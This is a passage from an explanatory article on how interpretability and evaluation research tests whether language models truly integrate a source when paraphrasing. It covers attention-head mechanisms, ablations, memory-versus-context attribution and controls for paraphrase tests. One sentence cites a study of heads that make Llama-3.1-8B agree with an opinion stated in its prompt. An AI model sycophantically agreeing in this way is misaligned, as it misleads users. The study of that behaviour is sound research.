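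The recitation and the problem-solving were separate runs, so a model that could recite the facts on request may still have failed to look them up while solving the problem. Du and colleagues also blocked the model's attention to all the padding, so it could use only the facts and the question, which remained just as far apart. On a simple task of adding three numbers from a list, Llama's accuracy fell from 97% to 47% with 30,000 blocked tokens. The blocked text can't have distracted the model, so the distance itself seems to have lowered its accuracy, perhaps because the model had seen few examples of such long distances in training.

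Larger models were less affected. GPT-4o and Gemini 2.0 made no errors on the addition task even with 30,000 blank spaces in the middle, though their scores on some other tasks fell. These are all older models, and Du and colleagues didn't test whether the larger ones could recite the facts.

Zhang and colleagues tried to reduce the effect of distance on NoLiMa scores. They left the text unchanged but altered the position values inside the model, so that it treated the needle as closer to the question. When they marked the needle by hand, Qwen2.5-7B's average score rose from 28.5% to 47.3%. When they used some of the model's own attention heads to pick out the relevant sentences, the score reached 46.1%, so those heads were already locating the needle fairly well. The model still answered more than half the questions wrong. Since it scored only 36.7% even at 4,000 tokens, its main weakness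 may be in connecting the question to the needle, which moving the needle closer can't fix.

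## What happens inside a model when it copies meaning instead of exact words?

A NoLiMa score shows whether a model answered correctly, but the model could have reached that answer through several different internal steps. Researchers who have the model's weights can examine those steps by measuring what individual attention heads read and write, then disabling some heads and checking which abilities the model loses. They have found some heads that copy exact tokens and others that appear to copy word meanings.

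### Induction heads

The best-understood copying mechanism is the induction head. Olsson, Elhage and colleagues (2022), in *In-context Learning and Induction Heads*, define it by two properties, which they measure on a random sequence of tokens that appears twice:

- **Prefix matching:** the head attends to the token that came right after an earlier occurrence of the current token.
- **Copying:** the head makes the token it attends to more likely to come next.

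If B followed A earlier in the text, an induction head favours B when A appears again. For example, after "The cat sat on the mat. The cat", it favours "sat on the mat".

The mechanism needs two heads in different layers. The first adds to each position a record of the token before it. In the Orsel notice's phrase "closed on 4 May", the position of "4" would also record that "on" came before it. Suppose the model is quoting the notice and has just written "closed on". The second head, called the induction head, attends to the position whose record matches "on", which is the position of "4", and makes "4" more likely as the next token. The same process then makes "May" more likely after "4". Models with only one layer don't develop induction heads.

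The rule works for any A and B, including nonsense, so it needs no information about meaning. Olsson and colleagues suggested that heads like these might do a "fuzzy" version, matching tokens that are similar but not identical. They had good causal evidence that induction heads matter in small models, but mostly correlational evidence for large ones. *Retrofitting Unbounded Context onto Stock Language Models* (2026) found that classic induction makes up less than 2% of what attention does on ordinary prose.

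### Two routes for copying

Fuzzy matching between single tokens can't easily explain how a model translates a word, because the word and its translation may have different numbers of tokens. Feucht, Todd and colleagues (2025), in *The Dual-Route Model of Induction*, proposed that models have a second kind of induction head that copies whole words. They call these concept induction heads, and they call the ordinary kind token induction heads.

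The idea comes from research on reading. Psychologists distinguish a route that turns letters into sounds from one that goes straight to a word's meaning. In deep dyslexia, the first route is damaged and the second still partly works. One patient read "canary" as "parrot" and "college" as "school".

Feucht and colleagues used patching to find the two kinds of head. Patching means taking a component's output from one run of the model and inserting it into another. For the word "footbridge", split into the tokens "foot" and "bridge", the experiment would work as follows.

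1. Build a clean prompt from a string of random tokens followed by "footbridge", then a new line with the same random tokens followed by "foot".
2. Build a corrupted prompt by replacing everything before the new line with other random tokens. The word "footbridge" no longer appears, so the model has nothing to copy.
3. Run the clean prompt and save one head's output at the last random token, just before the final "foot".
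4. Run the corrupted prompt with that output inserted at the same place, and measure how much the probability of "bridge" rises.

The head acts when the next token is "foot", but the measurement is of the token after that. A head that raises the probability of "bridge" must therefore carry information about more than the next token. The concept copying score is the average rise over 1,024 names and terms:

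concept score = average of [*P*(second token of the word, with the patch) − *P*(second token of the word, without it)]

The token copying score uses random tokens in place of a word, so there is no meaning to copy, and measures the very next token:

token score = average of [*P*(first random token, with the patch) − *P*(first random token, without it)]

A head could also get a high concept score by carrying a list of upcoming tokens without treating them as a word. To check this, Feucht and colleagues measured the effect on the second token of a random string. In all four models they tested, the largest effects were at most a third as large as for real words.

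Most of the heads with the highest concept scores were not among those with the highest token scores, and the two groups attended to different tokens. When a model was about to copy "windowpane", which it read as the tokens "window", "p" and "ane", token heads attended to the token that came next and concept heads attended to the last one, "ane". Earlier research had found that models tend to store information about a whole word at its last token.

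Each head had a tiny effect on its own. The strongest concept head in Llama-2-7B, a 2023 model from Meta, raised the probability of the second token by 0.0011, about ten times as much as the next strongest did. The scores are useful for ranking heads, but the evidence that these heads matter comes from disabling many of them together.

### Disabling one route at a time

Feucht and colleagues gave the models a list of ten words followed by a second list, which the model had to complete. The second list contained translations, synonyms, antonyms, capitalised versions or exact copies. In a further version, both lists consisted of nonsense made from random tokens. To disable a head, they replaced its output with its average output on unrelated documents. The results for Llama-2-7B were as follows:

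| Task | Token heads disabled | Concept heads disabled |
|---|---|---|
| Copying nonsense | Fails | Little change |
| Translation, synonyms and antonyms | Little change | Accuracy falls |
| Copying English words | Little change | Little change |
| Capitalising English words | Little change | Little change |

The top half of the table is good evidence for two separate routes, because each kind of damage affects a task that the other doesn't. But the separation was weaker when each word was a single token, so token heads may help with some translations. The experiment also counted an answer as correct if its first token was right.

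Llama-3-8B and OLMo-2-7B gave similar results, though disabling concept heads in OLMo-2 also made it worse at copying nonsense. The results for Pythia-6.9B were less clear. Disabling its token heads made it worse at translation, synonyms and antonyms as well as at copying nonsense, but it mostly kept its ability to copy and capitalise English words. Feucht and colleagues say they have no good explanation. They suggest the two routes may not have fully separated, since Pythia was trained on 0.3 trillion tokens and the other models on at least 2 trillion.

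Another experiment tested whether concept heads carry information that is independent of language. The researchers took the outputs of the top concept heads while Llama-2-7B was translating a word such as "child" from Spanish to Italian, and inserted them into a run in which the model was translating a different word from Japanese to Chinese. The model then wrote the Chinese word for "child". So the heads had carried over the concept, while other parts of the model determined the output language. The effect was strongest when the researchers used about 80 heads.

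Later studies of other tasks are consistent with this account. In *A Mechanistic Understanding of Pronoun Fidelity in LLMs* (2026), a model had to use the pronoun that the text had paired with a person's occupation. Removing a small set of concept-copying heads greatly reduced accuracy, which suggests that such heads may help carry pairings as well as single words. *Tracing mechanisms of sycophantic agreement in language models* (2026) examined the heads that make Llama-3.1-8B agree with an opinion in its prompt. These heads still produced agreement when the opinion described an answer without using any of its tokens. Only seven of the model's 1,024 heads met both criteria for an induction head, and none of the ten strongest opinion heads was among them.

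### A sentence that came out reworded

Feucht and colleagues also asked the damaged models to copy whole sentences. In one, from Vladimir Nabokov's *Pale Fire*, the narrator says that he has reread his comments on a poet's lines and often caught himself "borrowing a kind of opalescent light from my poet's fiery orb". The intact Llama-2-7B copied the sentence exactly. With the top 32 token heads disabled, the model paraphrased it, changing "in many cases" to "many times", moving the "fiery orb" ahead of the "opalescent light", and leaving out the remark that the rereading was "not without pleasure".

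The model paraphrased without being asked to. It had lost much of its ability to copy token by token but could still reproduce most of the meaning. The researchers chose to disable 32 heads because disabling that number produced this effect without stopping the copying altogether.

Rewording can therefore come from a mechanism that copies the meaning of one word at a time. A model could turn "footbridge" into "crossing", "closed" into "shut" and "rust" into "corroded" without working out what the whole notice implies for a visitor on 6 May, so a reworded answer doesn't prove that the model has integrated the passage.

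OLMo-2's version of the Nabokov sentence kept most of the words but got a relation between them wrong. It still has the poet's lines, the pleasure and the opalescent light, but the narrator rereads the lines instead of his own comments on them. Pythia did worse with 32 heads disabled. Its version said that the narrator found his comments "in general, true", which is not in the original.

These few examples come from damaged models, and the main experiments used lists of single words. The examples show that word-by-word rewording is possible, but not how often an intact model paraphrases a retrieved document that way.

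Llama-2-7B could still copy English words after losing either its top token heads or its top concept heads, so a model can copy ordinary text with either kind of head. A model that repeats the Orsel notice exactly may have chosen "4" because it followed "on", or it may have carried over the meaning of "footbridge" and expressed it in the same word. Token matching gives the same result in both cases, so a verbatim answer doesn't prove that the model ignored the meaning.

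### Heads that retrieve from a long text

The lists in the dual-route experiments were short. To answer from a long source, a model also has to find the right place to copy from. Wu, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Retrieval Head Mechanistically Explains Long-Context Factuality*, looked for the heads that do this, using needle tests in which the model has to repeat the needle. For each token that the model writes, a head gets credit if the token it attends to most is inside the needle and is identical to the token the model writes. The retrieval score is

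retrieval score = number of needle tokens the head copies ÷ number of tokens in the needle

A head that copies nine tokens of a ten-token needle scores 0.9. Wu and colleagues averaged each head's score over about 600 tests per model and called it a retrieval head if its average reached 0.1. Only 3% to 6% of heads met this threshold, and 45% to 73% scored zero.

Disabling these retrieval heads did much more damage than disabling the same number of random heads. In one test, the needle was a sentence naming eating a sandwich in Dolores Park as the best thing to do in San Francisco on a sunny day. With some retrieval heads disabled, the model's answer included the sandwich but left out the park. With all of them disabled, it gave a fluent but made-up answer about visiting the Golden Gate Bridge. Disabling retrieval heads made little difference on questions that a model answered directly from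 parametric memory.

A fixed list of retrieval heads describes only average behaviour. Lin, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Retrieval Heads are Dynamic*, applied the same copying test to each token separately. In Llama-3.1-8B, about 13 heads passed the test at a typical step, but 238 different heads passed it at least once. Tracing one answer with the fixed list could therefore miss heads that mattered for a particular word.

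The retrieval score has a more serious limitation for studying paraphrase, because it requires the attended token to equal the generated one. A head that attends to "rust" while the model writes "corroded" gets no credit, however much it contributed. The heads that the score does identify are still useful. In *From Interpretability to Performance*, Ma and Okazaki (2026) used it to choose heads to disable, then trained models to prefer their normal answers to the ones they gave without those heads. Llama-3.1-8B's score on a set of long-text tasks rose from 46.4 to 48.7, compared with 47.0 when they disabled random heads instead.

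Zhang, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Query-Focused Retrieval Heads Improve Long-Context Reasoning and Re-ranking*, dropped the requirement that the tokens match. They measured how much attention a head pays from the question to the relevant document:

query-focused score = total attention from all question tokens to the relevant document ÷ number of question tokens

This calculation doesn't use the answer, so a head can score well even when the question, source and answer all use different words. Zhang and colleagues ranked the heads of Llama-3.1-8B using 70 examples from a test of long chat histories. Only 8 of the top 32 were also among the top 32 by the copying score. Disabling the 32 query-focused heads almost completely destroyed the model's performance on a needle test, while disabling the 32 copying heads did much less damage. This is striking because needle tests reward exact copying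 and were the basis for choosing the copying heads.

A model that can copy meaning from nearby text may still need exact words to find a distant passage. In *Retrofitting Unbounded Context onto Stock Language Models*, when a question described an item without using any of its content words, models answered correctly at least nine times in ten if the item was about 1,000 tokens back, but almost never at 32,000 and 128,000 tokens. When the question used the item's own word, Mistral-7B still answered correctly about nine times in ten at 32,000 tokens, as did Llama-3.1-70B at 128,000. These are older models, and GPT-5's results on NoLiMa questions suggest that newer ones have largely overcome the problem.

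### Measuring what a head writes

Both of these scores depend on where a head reads, but two heads can attend to the same word and pass on different information. *Logit-Contribution Scoring Identifies Non-Literal Retrieval Heads* (Gema, Alex and Minervini, July 2026) introduced a score based on what a head writes.

At each position in the text, a transformer keeps a long list of numbers, called a vector, and every head adds its own vector to it. When a head reads position *j*, it adds

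*o*ⱼ = *α*ⱼ × *W* *v*ⱼ

Here *α*ⱼ is the share of the head's attention on position *j*, *v*ⱼ is the information the head takes from there, and *W* is a table of learned numbers that converts this information into the form the head writes.

After the last layer, the model compares the finished vector with a fixed vector for each token in its vocabulary. Multiplying the two vectors number by number and adding up the results gives the token's logit, and a higher logit means a higher probability. Because the finished vector is a sum, each head's addition makes its own contribution to the logit. If *u* is the vector for the correct answer token, the contribution from position *j* is

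*φ*ⱼ = *u* · *o*ⱼ = *α*ⱼ × (*u* · *W* *v*ⱼ)

The first factor measures how strongly the head reads the position, and the second measures how much the information it writes favours the answer. In one of the paper's examples, a head gives 30% of its attention to the right position but writes nothing that favours the answer, so its contribution is about zero. Another head gives that position only 8% of its attention but contributes 1.3. Ranking the two heads by attention would put the first one higher.

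Some heads favour the answer token wherever they read, for example because it is a common word. To correct for this, Gema and colleagues subtract the contribution that a stretch of the surrounding text makes, scaled to the length of the needle. For a needle of *n* tokens in a text of *N* tokens, the score is the average, over all the correct answer tokens that the model writes, of

(sum of *φ*ⱼ inside the needle) − *n* ÷ (*N* − *n*) × (sum of *φ*ⱼ outside it)

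In the worked example, the answer is "Yuki" and the needle takes up 12 of 3,000 tokens. The needle contributes 4.7 and the rest of the text contributes 58.3. The score is 4.7 − (12 ÷ 2,988) × 58.3, or about 4.5. Part of the 4.7 comes from a position where the head attends to "Kiasma", the name of a museum in Helsinki, and its output favours "Yuki".

Gema and colleagues call this non-literal retrieval, because the head attends to one word and promotes another. Earlier layers have probably moved information about Yuki to the position of "Kiasma", where the later head reads it. The method therefore finds heads that don't copy the token they attend to. But the name "Yuki" is in the needle, as in all NoLiMa questions, so the experiment didn't test whether these heads can supply a word that the source lacks. The copying score misses most of this activity. Its top head averaged 0.97 on ordinary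 needle tests and 0.03 on NoLiMa.

### Testing the heads that write the answer

Gema and colleagues tested their choice of heads by disabling them and running 800 other NoLiMa questions, with texts of 1,000 to 5,000 tokens. They scored the answers with ROUGE-L, which is based on the longest sequence of words, in order, that an answer shares with the correct one. Qwen3-8B, an open-weight model with 1,152 heads, scored as follows:

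| Heads disabled in Qwen3-8B | ROUGE-L |
|---|---|
| None | 0.401 |
| Random heads (5 to 50) | 0.358 to 0.402 |
| Top 50 by copying score, measured on NoLiMa | 0.337 |
| Top 50 by copying score, measured on ordinary needle tests | 0.292 |
| Top 50 by attention to the needle, minus attention elsewhere | 0.148 |
| Top 50 by logit contribution | 0.000 |

The best existing method scored 0.292. A control that still compares the needle with the rest of the text, but ignores what the heads write, scored 0.148. This control accounts for about half of the improvement over 0.292, which means much of the benefit comes from comparing attention inside and outside the needle and no longer requiring identical tokens. Gema and colleagues didn't include the query-focused heads in this comparison.

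A score of zero could also mean that the model had stopped working. To rule this out, the researchers asked it to name the countries that cities belong to, answer 100 popular factual questions, and do sums such as 47 + 23. Accuracy stayed close to normal, so the model could still recall facts, calculate and write answers when it didn't have to consult a long text.

Another objection is that the method is circular, because it picks heads that push towards the answer, and removing those must make the answer less likely. Gema and colleagues responded by disabling the 50 heads with the most negative scores, which they describe as contributing to the answer mainly from outside the needle, and performance hardly changed. But a head also gets a negative score if it reads the needle and pushes against the answer. Removing such a head shouldn't do any harm, so the control is weaker than it looks.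 Tasks that weren't used to choose the heads provide better evidence. On MuSiQue, where each question requires facts from several paragraphs, Qwen3-8B's accuracy fell from 0.55 to 0.08, while disabling random heads made little difference.

The method worked less consistently on other models. In Google's Gemma-3-27B, disabling the top 20 heads by logit contribution left a ROUGE-L of 0.369, while disabling the top 20 from the attention-only control lowered it to 0.118. This may be because the score treats each head's addition as if it reached the output unchanged, although later layers can strengthen, cancel or transform it. Correcting for some of these changes helped when the researchers disabled many heads but made the choice of the first few worse. The Gemma-3-27B result remains largely unexplained. On MuSiQue, disabling heads chosen by the older copying score did more damage than disabling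 those chosen by the new method in both Gemma models and in OLMo-3.1-32B.

Disabling the heads also lowered scores on ordinary needle tests in five of the six models, though by less than on NoLiMa, so the heads aren't specific to non-literal retrieval. *Late Attention Layers Alone Can Copy Entity Tokens* (2026) points out that copying involves both selecting a source and transferring its content, and many of the same heads may do this whether or not the wording matches. The fall in accuracy on MuSiQue doesn't show that these heads combine facts, because a model that can't retrieve the separate facts will also fail to combine them.

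## How can a model pass a paraphrase test without integrating the source?

A model can pass a paraphrase test without taking in what the source says. It may already know the fact, the paraphrase may keep the words that reveal the answer, the answer may be easy to guess, or the model may replace words with synonyms one sentence at a time. A control for one of these problems can easily miss another.

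### The model already knew the fact

A model that learned in training that the Orsel footbridge closed on 4 May can give that date with the town's notice, a paraphrase of it or no source at all. The no-source baseline therefore limits how much credit the source can get. Xia (2026), in *Diagnosing Evidence Utilization in Long-Context and Retrieval-Augmented Language Models*, gives the example of two systems that both score 0.60 with the source. Without it, one scores 0.10 and the other 0.50, so the source added five times as much in the first case. Xia also tests each model on just the passages that contain the evidence, and calculates how much of the possible gain the model achieved:

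share of gain = (score with the full source − score without it) ÷ (score with only the relevant passages − score without it)

If the relevant passages alone brought both systems to 0.70, the shares would be 83% and 50%. The formula is meaningless when those passages add nothing, which can happen if the model already answers most of the questions correctly without them.

A tester can also drop the questions that models answer correctly without the source. *RECON* (2026), a test of reasoning over long case files, put 1,604 questions to GPT-5.1, GPT-4.1 mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash without the files, and removed the 190 (11.8%) that at least two of the three answered correctly. Some of the remaining questions may still be answerable without the files, because the filter keeps any that only one model got right and the prompt told the models not to answer unless they were confident. Someone testing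 a single model would do better to remove every question that model answers correctly without the source when told to guess if unsure.

A model can know an answer without using that knowledge, however. Fasolino (2026), in *In RAG We Trust?*, tested a compressed version of Llama 3.1 8B that scored 83.7% with no passages and 77.6% with retrieved ones. The test had only 37 distinct questions, and the prompts differed, with one telling the model to use its own knowledge and the other telling it to answer only from the passages. When Fasolino supplied true but irrelevant passages with the passages-only prompt, the model declined to answer in all 147 runs, although it knew most of the answers. So despite its very high no-source baseline, the model apparently didn't fall back on memory when told not to.

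*Retrieval-Augmented Generation in the Agentic Era* (2026) therefore sets two conditions for crediting retrieval with a correct answer. The model must be unable to answer correctly without the evidence, and the evidence must have changed its answer. A no-source baseline checks only the first condition.

In *Cited but Unused*, Abbas, Zia and Windridge (2026) tested whether answers depended on the source by changing it. They had six open models (0.5 to 14 billion parameters) answer questions from retrieved passages. They then chose a number that appeared in both the answer and the passages, such as a year, replaced it throughout the passages with a false one, and asked again. If a model still gave the original number, they counted the answer as coming from memory. This happened in 1.2% to 15.7% of the cases with a clear result, depending on the model.

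The rate also depended on the size of the change. For Qwen2.5-7B, it was 4.6% when the false year was two to five years off and 16.3% when it was 120 to 200 years off. Some models may have read the passage and rejected an absurd date, which the method would count as answering from memory. In about a quarter of its cases, the 14-billion-parameter Qwen model gave both the altered number and the one it remembered, and wrote that the source seemed wrong. That response requires the model to compare the source with its own knowledge, so it is better evidence of integration than repeating the false number.

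In 220 cases, Qwen2.5-7B could produce the original number without any passages. When given the altered passages, it followed them in 191 of those cases. This suggests that models pass paraphrase tests from memory less often than a no-source baseline would imply. But most paraphrase tests use sources that agree with what the model knows, and a model may rely on its memory more when the source doesn't contradict it.

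Tracing doesn't solve the problem. Abbas and colleagues compared ten ways to pick out answers that came from memory. They scored each method by AUC, the probability that it ranks a randomly chosen answer from memory above a randomly chosen answer from the source, so 0.5 is no better than guessing. The best methods compared the model's predictions at the disputed number with and without the passages, and averaged 0.79. Checking whether the passages supported the answer averaged 0.51, and ContextCite also got 0.51 in a separate run on Qwen2.5-7B. They concluded that even their best signal measured what a model had in memory, not what it used to answer.

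### The attribution blind spot

*The Attribution Blind Spot* (Yu, Xing and colleagues, 2026) is named for cases in which a model's memory and the retrieved document agree, so the answer looks the same whichever one produced it. The researchers looked for a difference inside the model instead.

They tested nine variants of Llama, Mistral and Qwen models on 250 short Wikipedia passages per model. They labelled half the passages as seen in training because these came from copies of Wikipedia made before 20 March 2017, and half as unseen because these dated from after 1 February 2018.

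1. Have the model continue the text with the passage in front of it, and again without the passage.
2. In selected layers, record the vector at the last token in each case and subtract one from the other.
3. Reduce each difference to a single number by measuring it along the direction in which such differences vary most.
4. Train a simple classifier to tell seen passages from unseen ones using these numbers.

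For each layer, the number is

shift = (vector with the passage − vector without it) · direction

The classifiers, which also used some measurements of the models' outputs, separated the two groups with an AUC of 0.71 to 0.95. Methods based on the probability the model assigns to the passage's text were near chance, and the best scored 0.55 to 0.60. Removing the output measurements lowered the classifiers' average AUC only from 0.836 to 0.833, so almost all the useful information was internal to the models.

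Yu and colleagues ruled out some simpler explanations. When they shuffled the labels, the AUC fell to about 0.50. When they used unseen passages on topics similar to the seen ones, the AUC changed by less than 0.06 in the three models they checked. On MIMIR, another set of Wikipedia passages, the method did no better than chance (AUC 0.48 to 0.55). They attribute this to differences in where MIMIR's two groups of passages came from.

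The dates may be a bigger problem, because every passage labelled as seen was older than every passage labelled as unseen. The classifiers may partly have detected the age of the text. The models also date from about 2024, so they could well have trained on articles written after February 2018. Yu and colleagues acknowledge that their labels indicate likely rather than verified exposure.

Even a perfect version of this method would detect only earlier exposure to a text, not the source of a particular answer. A model may have seen a document in training and still answer from the retrieved copy. It may also know the facts in an unseen document from other texts. If the method flagged the Orsel notice, a tester would have good reason to replace it with an invented one, but still wouldn't know where the answer "4 May" came from. Changing the date in the notice to 14 May and asking again would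 be more informative.

### Rewording a text the model knows

A model may have an advantage on a paraphrase test if it has already met the same fact in different wording during training. *Soft Contamination Means Benchmarks Test Shallow Generalization* (2026) reports that training models on items with the same meaning as benchmark questions raised accuracy on MuSR, a reasoning benchmark, by up to 22 percentage points, while scores on a control benchmark stayed flat.

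In *When AI Writes, Who Gets Cited?*, Alemohammad, Zhang and colleagues (2026) ran into this problem when they studied which research papers models choose to cite. They showed eleven models random sets of 30 papers from a collection of 120 and let them cite at most ten. They used real titles and abstracts but invented the authors' names, randomised the years and left out citation counts. The models still strongly favoured some papers, and largely the same ones. One possible reason was that the models had memorised the abstracts in training, along with how often people cited each paper.

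To test this, the researchers had each of the eleven models rewrite all 120 titles and abstracts, then had GPT-5 mini choose again from each rewritten collection. They set three requirements for a valid paraphrase:

- On average, at most 5% of the five-word runs could match the original.
- The average length had to stay within 15% of the original.
- An index of how far each paper concerned core methods, as opposed to applications, had to correlate above 0.95 with the original index.

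They excluded the output of four rewriting models. Two had kept too much of the original wording, with overlaps of 13.7% and 14.8%. The other two had summarised the abstracts instead of paraphrasing them, which made them 15% and 19% shorter and changed the index too much. Three more models narrowly missed one requirement, and four met them all.

GPT-5 mini's preferences barely changed with those four valid rewrites. After a correction for noise, they correlated with the original preferences at 0.96 to 1.00. The two summarised collections had the lowest correlations, about 0.92. These results are good evidence that the preferences didn't depend on exact wording. But Alemohammad and colleagues acknowledge that paraphrasing can't rule out that a model recognises a familiar paper from the meaning of its abstract. Someone who had read "Distilling Knowledge by Mimicking Features" would probably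 recognise its method in any accurate description.

The requirements may even have made recognition easier. The index counts keywords such as "teacher", "student" and "logit", so a rewrite had to retain much of the technical vocabulary to keep the index stable. In every rewritten collection, at least 68 of the 120 records still shared a five-word run with the original.

Papers that no model could have seen in training are a stronger control. In a later part of the experiment, models also chose among papers that other runs had just generated. Each model still preferred some papers to others, but the correlation between different models' preferences was 0.20 for the generated papers and 0.68 for the real ones. The models may have agreed more on the real papers because they recognised them, or because the generated papers were more alike and gave them less to agree on.

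### The paraphrase kept the decisive words

A paraphrase can change most of a text and still leave the answer easy to find. The reworded Orsel notice says officials shut the crossing "on the fourth of May". It shares few words with the original, but one of them is "May", which is enough to answer a question about the month. The notice contains only one date, so a program that copies the first date it finds will correctly answer any question about when the bridge closed.

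A program that returns the first date in the source still answers correctly when the tester changes 4 May to 14 May, so the tester needs a source in which the first date is not the correct answer. The table shows the answers to "When did the footbridge close?"

| Source | Correct answer | Model that remembers 4 May | Program that copies the first date |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original notice | 4 May | 4 May | 4 May |
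| Paraphrase | 4 May | 4 May | 4 May |
| None | Unknown | 4 May | No answer |
| Notice with "14 May" | 14 May | 4 May | 14 May |
| "The footbridge reopened on 4 May after closing on 27 April." | 27 April | 4 May | 4 May |

Words that determine the answer can also remain outside the text that the tester edits. In their first version of the substitution test, Abbas and colleagues changed numbers in the body of each passage but not in its title, so a passage edited to say 2029 could still be titled "2016 Summer Olympics". If a model took 2016 from the title, the test counted its answer as memory even though the model had used the source. Depending on the model, 31% to 95% of the answers first attributed to memory had the true number visible in a title or in the question. Correcting the mistake roughly halved the measured rates of answers from memory.

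A paraphrase test would tend to produce false passes if the tester leaves the answer elsewhere in the input. For example, if the tester rewords a notice but keeps the heading "Footbridge closed from 4 May", the model can answer from the heading without using the paraphrase. The tester therefore has to check everything the model receives, including titles, captions and file names. The tester can also give the model only the words that the two versions share, in random order. If the model still answers correctly, the question doesn't require it to understand the paraphrase.

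### The question was easy to guess

Suppose the question is "Can I walk across the Orsel footbridge on 6 May?" People rarely ask this about a bridge that is obviously open, so a model might answer no without using the notice. That answer would be correct for the original notice and for every paraphrase of it.

Adding paraphrases doesn't reliably fix this. A model that guessed yes or no at random would get an original question and five paraphrases all right only about once in 64 attempts. But a model that always answered no would get all six right whenever the correct answer was no, so it would pass half the test if that were true of half the questions. If the tester pairs each source with an edited version that reverses the answer, and counts only the pairs the model gets completely right, a model that always gives the same answer scores zero.

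*Strategic Navigation or Stochastic Search?* (2026) tested how often six models could answer a benchmark's questions about 800 PDF documents without seeing the documents. The researchers told the models to guess even when unsure. The models answered 11.2% of the questions correctly on average, ranging from 9.1% (Claude Haiku 4.5) to 15.2% (GPT-5). The researchers estimate that about 3 percentage points of the average came from chance on yes-or-no and two-option questions, and about 8 from memory. GPT-5, for example, correctly gave 1934 as the year a restaurant called Chicken Annie's Original opened.

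A model given the documents can answer some questions correctly by copying a number next to a familiar word. A no-source test accounts for guessing and memory but not for this copying, so the paper goes too far in concluding that when a model scores above 80% with the documents, the additional 70 points or more represent genuine comprehension.

### The model swapped synonyms sentence by sentence

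Asking for the answer in new words prevents direct copying, but a model can comply by rewording each sentence separately. One way to do this is with concept induction heads, which carry over the meaning of single words. Suppose the Orsel notice has a second sentence, "It reopened two days later." A model could write, "The crossing shut on 4 May after a check revealed corrosion in its cables. It opened again two days afterwards." This answer is accurate and would pass most paraphrase tests, but the model didn't have to connect the two sentences to write it.

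A question about 7 May requires that connection, because the visitor can cross only if the bridge has reopened by then. The tester can change "two days" to "two weeks", which should reverse the answer although the first sentence stays the same. The tester can also put both facts in one sentence, such as "The footbridge was closed from 4 to 6 May." If the model answers that version correctly but fails when the facts are in separate sentences, it can handle the dates but has trouble combining the sentences.

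Rewording a source sentence by sentence isn't evidence against integration either. A model may restate a short notice this way because doing so is sensible, even when it could also answer questions about the notice.

### How much should a pass count?

The value of a pass depends on how often models that don't integrate the source would pass anyway. Bayes' rule gives the probability that a model integrates the source after it has passed:

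*P*(integrates | pass) = *P*(pass | integrates) × *P*(integrates) ÷ *P*(pass)

Suppose that a tester considers integration as likely as not before the test, and that models that integrate the source pass 90% of the time. If other models pass 60% of the time, the result is

(0.90 × 0.50) ÷ (0.90 × 0.50 + 0.60 × 0.50) = 0.60

The pass raises the probability only from 50% to 60%. If other models pass just 10% of the time, the same calculation gives 90%.

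Controls can turn the weak test into the strong one. In a hypothetical group of 100 models that don't integrate the source, 60 pass: 35 already know the facts, 15 rely on decisive words that the paraphrase kept, and 10 guess. Using invented facts stops the 35 from passing and raises the probability that a passing model integrates the source to 78%. Removing the decisive words as well means only the 10 guessers still pass, which raises the probability to 90%.

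| Share of other models that pass | Starting at 50% | Starting at 20% |
|---|---|---|
| 60% | 60% | 27% |
| 25% | 78% | 47% |
| 10% | 90% | 69% |

Repeating the weak test with another paraphrase would add much less evidence than a control. If the two results were independent, a second pass would raise the probability that the model integrated the source from 60% to 69%. But a model that passed the first time because it had learned the fact in training will almost certainly pass again, so the real increase would be smaller.

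With these rates, a failure on the weak test is more informative than a pass. Only 10% of models that integrate the source fail, compared with 40% of the others, so a failure lowers the probability of integration from 50% to 20%. This calculation assumes that models that integrate the source rarely fail.

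## How can a model fail a paraphrase test for reasons other than poor integration?

A failed paraphrase test is strong evidence against integration only if models that integrate the source rarely fail it. In the weak test described above, 10% of models that integrate the source fail, compared with 40% of the others. Suppose faults in the test also cause a quarter of the models that would otherwise have passed to fail. The failure rates rise to 32.5% and 55%, and a failure then lowers the probability of integration from 50% to 37%, instead of to 20%.

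A model can fail a paraphrase test because the paraphrase changes the meaning or is hard to read, the search program fetches a different document, or the scorer rejects correct answers.

### The paraphrase changed the meaning

How often a paraphrase keeps the meaning depends on who writes it and the kind of rewording. When people checked the paraphrases that two models wrote for *Say It Another Way* (2025), the share they accepted ranged from 33.4% to 92.1% across models and kinds of rewording. They rejected some paraphrases only for sounding unnatural. For example, one paraphrase changed "trying to calm [someone] down" to "trying to pacify [someone] down", which one checker rejected as unrealistic and another accepted.

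Even a one-word change can alter what counts as a good answer. Perçin, Su and colleagues (2025), in *Investigating the Robustness of Retrieval-Augmented Generation at the Query Level*, reworded a question about when the Cannes film festival takes place as "When might the Cannes Film Festival be held?" They treat this added ambiguity as a change that keeps the meaning the same or very similar. Rewording questions this way lowered the accuracy of three models with 7 to 8 billion parameters, even when the models received only documents relevant to the question. But "might" makes an estimate a reasonable answer. If a tester asked when the Orsel footbridge might have closed, a model could read the notice correctly, answer "probably in early May", and get no credit.

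*LLMs Show Surface-Form Brittleness Under Paraphrase Stress Tests* may have the same problem. It tested two 7-billion-parameter models on ARC, a set of multiple-choice school science questions.

| Model answering | Questions | Original wording | Reworded |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 300 easier | 90% | 84% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 299 harder | 89% | 83% |
| Mistral-7B | 300 easier | 84% | 74% |
| Mistral-7B | 299 harder | 75% | 69% |

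The models had no source, so these drops of 6 to 10 points aren't direct evidence about integration. The paper suggests that the models had partly memorised the questions or relied on their phrasing. But its automatic checks required only that a paraphrase wasn't empty, differed from the original and wasn't much shorter. Manual inspection found some paraphrases that added or left out information. A 6-point drop on 300 questions is 18 fewer correct answers, so about 20 faulty paraphrases could account for it.

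The equivalence checks described earlier can catch such faults, but a tester who applies them only to the failures will tend to excuse the model, because any large set of paraphrases contains some bad ones, even among the questions the model got right. A better method is to have people judge a mix of failed and passed items without knowing which are which. If bad paraphrases are no more common among the failed items than the passed ones, changes in meaning probably don't explain the failures.

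### The paraphrase was harder to read

A paraphrase can keep the meaning but use longer words or more tangled grammar. Cao, Bhandari and colleagues (2025), in *Out of Style*, rewrote questions in several ways, one of which made them harder to read. They measured difficulty with the Flesch Reading Ease score, where a higher score means easier text:

score = 206.835 − 1.015 × (words ÷ sentences) − 84.6 × (syllables ÷ words)

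Their harder questions had to score below 60. "On what date did the bridge for walkers in Orsel shut?" has 11 words and 13 syllables, and scores 96. "On what date was pedestrian access to the Orsel crossing discontinued?" also has 11 words but 20 syllables, and scores 42.

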